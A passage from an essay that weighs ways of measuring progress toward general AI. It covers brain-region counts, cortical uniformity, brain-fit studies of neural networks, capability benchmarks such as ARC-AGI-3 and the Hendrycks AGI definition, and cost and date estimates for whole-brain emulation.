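If each region takes twice as much effort as the one before, 94 percent of the work remains when the count reaches 83 percent, and the last region alone takes half of the total. If better tools instead halve the effort with each region, the first four regions contain 94 percent of the work, and a count of 17 percent badly understates the progress.

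Nobody knows the real pattern, but there are reasons to expect later regions to be harder. Researchers started with regions whose inputs and outputs they could identify, such as the retina, the cochlea, the first visual areas and the cerebellum. Watts could model the auditory brainstem years before neuroscientists had comparable knowledge of the auditory cortex. Today's best models still match a monkey's visual areas much better than its frontal cortex, which matters more for planning.

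Mapping neurons is getting cheaper, however. Schons puts the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on small animals, although proofreading a mouse neuron still costs about $1,000. Kurzweil relied on trends like this and often cited the Human Genome Project, which had sequenced about 1 percent of the genome halfway through its schedule and still finished on time. The comparison works for scanning, because one stretch of DNA is much like another and a faster machine speeds up the whole job. It works less well for finding out what a region does, because a method that succeeded in the cochlea may not help in the prefrontal cortex.

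Joining regions is hard even when each one works, unless one team builds them all by the same method, as Spaun's designers did. Twenty-four regions can have up to 552 one-way connections between them.

Four of the five premises are doubtful, so a count of 24 regions out of 300 could mean that researchers are 8 percent of the way to general AI, have barely started, or are nearly there.

### If the cortex repeats one circuit

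Vernon Mountcastle's work makes "nearly there" less absurd than it sounds. In the 1950s he discovered that neurons stacked in a vertical column of cortex respond to similar things. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex performs the same basic operation, so visual cortex would differ from auditory cortex mainly in its connections. Jeff Hawkins popularised the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, and it underlies the Thousand Brains Project's repeated modules. Kurzweil adopted it in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, which describes the neocortex as about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly 100 neurons each.

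If they are right, anyone who fully understood one patch of cortex could simulate the rest by copying that patch and changing its connections. On Glasser's map, the count could jump from 1 area to 360. This is a good reason to hope for fast progress, but it doesn't justify using the count to measure progress, because the count would stay near zero until the discovery and near its maximum afterwards.

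The best evidence for a common circuit is that cortex can take over functions it doesn't normally perform. In the ferrets, auditory cortex learned to process vision. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and when Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned two of them in 2011, the echoes activated what is normally visual cortex.

Other evidence suggests that the sameness has limits:

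- The ferrets' rewired cortex had a less orderly map of orientations than normal visual cortex, and the animals saw less sharply with it.
- Layer 4, where most sensory input arrives, is thick in a monkey's primary visual cortex and hard to find in its motor cortex.
- Guy Elston found that some neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex have over ten times as many spines, the small bumps that receive excitatory synapses, as similar neurons in primary visual cortex.
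- In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared gene activity in a visual and a frontal area of the mouse cortex. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most excitatory types appeared in only one of them.

These differences could be adjustments to one algorithm, much as engineers build small and large versions of the same network, or they could mean that different areas use different algorithms. Researchers can't yet tell which, because they don't know what the common algorithm would be.

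Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, extends the argument beyond the cortex. His 2022 essay series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and much of the basal ganglia, and makes up about 96 percent of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it starts with almost no useful content and acquires that content through a few learning algorithms. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits for drives such as hunger, pain and social instincts.

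On this view, an engineer needs the learning algorithms and some source of goals, but can leave out most of the small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The resulting AI might be very capable without having human motives, which is why Byrnes treats the subject as a safety problem. One brainstem nucleus would add as much to a count of regions as the whole cerebellum, though only the cerebellum would matter for building a general learner.

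The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against this in 2019, on the grounds that animals are born with much of what they need because evolution has shaped the rules that wire their brains. Byrnes can reply that the inborn skills belong to the steering subsystem, so the two disagree mainly about how much structure the cortex has before it learns anything. Language models support the weaker claim that a few learning methods can produce many abilities. But they learn from far more words than any child hears, so they don't show that the brain works the same way.

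### Whether better AI is more like the brain

An alternative to counting is to measure brain fit, which is how well a network's internal activity matches brain recordings. If AI systems become more like the brain as they become more capable, brain fit might show how far they are from general AI. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) presents the case for expecting this link. Across vision, hearing and language, networks that perform better have tended to fit neural data better. The proposed explanation is that a hard task has few efficient solutions, so evolution and engineers arrive at similar ones.

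When Schrimpf's team introduced Brain-Score in 2018, they found that vision networks with better object recognition also fit the brain better, up to about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Above that level, the relation was weak. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that it had since reversed. The best available fit to the monkey's visual area IT rises until networks reach about 70 percent accuracy and explain roughly half of the neural variance, then falls as accuracy increases further.

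The team found the same pattern in a second set of IT recordings, using hundreds of networks from one standardised library. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted the IT recordings no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019.

A further experiment suggests why. People marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise an object, and the researchers calculated which parts each network used. The closest network accounted for about half of the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks matched people less well, because they used backgrounds, textures and labels in the image. Training networks to use the same parts as people improved their fit to IT, so an accurate network can still be made more brain-like, although greater accuracy alone no longer achieves this.

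The networks in such a library differ in many ways at once, so changes in training data could be responsible for the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions. They fitted one curve to behavioural similarity, which compares the networks' mistakes with those of primates, and another to neural similarity:

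$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. Increasing $C$ from $10^6$ to $10^9$ raises the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.60 but the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.46. On this curve, the neural score never exceeds 0.48, however much computation is used. The networks' answers can keep becoming more like a primate's after their internal activity has stopped doing so.

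Gokce and Schrimpf found that as vision software improved, its match to the brain eventually levelled off, while Linsley's team found that it eventually declined. Höfling and colleagues suggest that even the earlier rise may not show that the networks were approaching the brain's own method, because it could reflect general-purpose visual features that many networks learn.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to find a continuing link. It compared 630 networks with fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. The language models were given written captions of the photographs instead. Brain fit correlated with benchmark scores at 0.89 across 36 language models and at 0.53 across 594 vision models. In networks followed through training, brain fit also rose before performance did. Shen and colleagues think brain-like representations could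 therefore be a necessary step towards greater ability.

The measure of fit Shen's team used, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is a weak point. It checks whether a network and a brain treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues tested CKA on brain recordings from people reading or hearing language. It gave a model about the same score for random strings as for the real text, and it scored untrained models above trained ones. Shen's team used a different kind of recording, so this doesn't refute their result, but their data need the same check.

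AlKhamissi's team used linear regression instead, because it did distinguish real text from random strings. They followed eight language models through training on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text). The models' fit to the language network, a set of brain regions mostly in the left hemisphere, levelled off after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. Their knowledge of grammar levelled off at about the same time, while their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving.

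People with damage confined to the language network can lose much of their language but still reason and do mathematics. An AI system could therefore match the language network perfectly and lack most of what general AI requires.

Finished models can also differ in ability while fitting the brain about equally well. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted the scans as well as models with up to 14 billion, while the smallest models did clearly worse. The team then compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely or deleting the smallest weights. Most compression methods made the models worse at grammar and discourse but barely changed their brain fit.

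*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) found that brain fit does matter. Researchers altered language models to reduce their fit while trying to preserve their ability to model text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that had kept their fit, and models tuned to fit the brain better often improved. Changing the fit directly gives stronger evidence than a correlation does. But the tasks tested language, so the result doesn't show that brain fit would help with planning or learning a new job.

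Findings differ on whether larger models fit brain data better. The 2025 review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes work in which brain fit grew with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain required multiplying the size by the same factor. AlKhamissi's team found that size did not reliably predict brain fit once they compared the same number of features from every model.

Brain fit can thus separate a poor network from a decent one, but it is a bad way to judge how close the most capable systems are to general AI, because among the most capable vision systems, greater capability no longer goes with closer brain fit.

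### General-purpose AI without simulated regions

When Kurzweil gave his count in 2006, no program could hold a conversation on almost any subject, write working software from a description, or explain what was happening in a photograph. General-purpose AI systems now do all three. Engineers built these systems by training large networks on GPUs, using the transformer design introduced in 2017 and enormous collections of text and images, without simulating any brain region in detail.

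Progress on unfamiliar problems has been especially fast. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on new interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best system scored about 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, the foundation reported 62.7 percent for Astra with its standard software. With software that uses OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9 percent. The foundation does not claim that Astra is general AI.

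Progress in mathematics has been similar. The news outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The best score was about 5 percent when that tier appeared in July 2025, although its publisher has since corrected and shortened the set.

Neither test covers everything people can do. But if progress towards general AI had depended on simulating brain regions, AI should have advanced far less than it did during twenty years without a validated set of simulations.

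Neuroscientists can reply that AI borrowed from the brain without simulating it. Demis Hassabis and colleagues made this case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* in 2017. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of real neurons. Convolutional networks took ideas from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries in visual cortex, and reinforcement learning drew on research into how animals learn. DeepMind's Atari-playing program stored its experiences and later trained on them again, which Hassabis and colleagues compare to the hippocampus replaying recent activity.

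In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and colleagues argued that AI has more to borrow from neuroscience. Animals move through a messy physical world more easily than AI systems do. Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to behave like the real one.

Neuroscience therefore deserves credit, though Hassabis was not a neutral judge, since he led DeepMind and had trained as a neuroscientist. In each of his examples, engineers took a principle from experiments or theory and wrote their own version of it, without waiting for a faithful model of a whole brain region. A count of simulated regions would not have included any of these contributions.

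Detailed models could still become useful to AI developers. *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, argues that whole-brain emulation requires producing partial emulations first, and that these would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. If so, simulating a few well-chosen regions could matter long before anyone simulates a complete brain. To support that prediction, somebody would have to show that a component taken from a simulated region improves an already strong AI system.

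### Measuring ability directly

A more direct way to judge progress is to test what AI systems can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define general AI as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, and give each a weight of 10 percent:

- general knowledge
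- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this measure, and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The scores are a year old and don't cover today's leading systems.

A total of abilities, like a total of regions, can be high even when something essential is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 percent overall and zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, much as Molaison did. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and high scores on ten separate tests don't guarantee that a system can combine the abilities over weeks of work.

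Their measure is still much better suited to the question than a count of regions. General AI is defined by what it can do, so a test of abilities doesn't depend on assumptions about how brains produce them. It also scores every design by the same standard. Spaun might earn a few points for working memory and for completing patterns. The Fugaku and Fudan simulations have far more neurons but would probably earn none, because neither can take in a question and answer it.

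An ability score can't replace biological tests for someone copying a brain, because a language model could reach 100 percent without resembling a brain at all.

### Dates and costs of whole-brain emulation

Copying a whole brain would avoid having to decide which regions matter. Schons has published rough estimates of when it could happen and what it would cost.

| Brain | Date | Cost | How far off the estimate could be |
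|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly | In three to eight years | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

The mouse and human estimates assume that somebody first emulates a smaller brain. The State of Brain Emulation Report gives a somewhat higher cost for that first step, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute also expects fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years, but this is hardly independent support, since its researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 emulation report with Schons and others.

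Costs have fallen quickly enough to make the mouse estimate believable. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that human proofreading for a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project could take 17 years. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would lower Wellcome's proofreading estimate to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons also expects savings from swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, and from protein labels that give each neuron its own colour code.

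His human estimate is less reliable. He gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome by scaling up from the mouse at current prices. That is more than his central estimate for the entire human emulation, so he must be assuming there that mapping will become much cheaper. For the map to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

Even with enough money, modellers could not get all the recordings of neural activity they need to set their models' parameters, because no existing method can record every neuron in a mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future. Modellers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody has yet shown to work at that scale.

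These obstacles are the main reason to expect general AI before emulation, as the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* did. Emulation depends on preserving, staining and imaging tissue, and faster computers can't speed up the chemistry. Schons expects AI to help a great deal with some steps but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Emulation also has far fewer people and far less money than AI development. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

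It is not certain that general AI will arrive before human brain emulation. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when general AI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. On a demanding definition, their median answer was 2050, slightly after Schons's date for a human emulation. However, Schons calls his own timeline optimistic, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Emulation could still come first if AI stalled for a long time and emulation funding increased greatly.

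Even then, an emulated person would be an expensive worker. If each GPU rents for $2 an hour, the 20,000 GPUs in Schons's estimate for a human-scale model would cost $40,000 an hour, and the model would probably think more slowly than a person. Running costs would have to fall several hundredfold before an emulation could compete with an employee paid $100 an hour.
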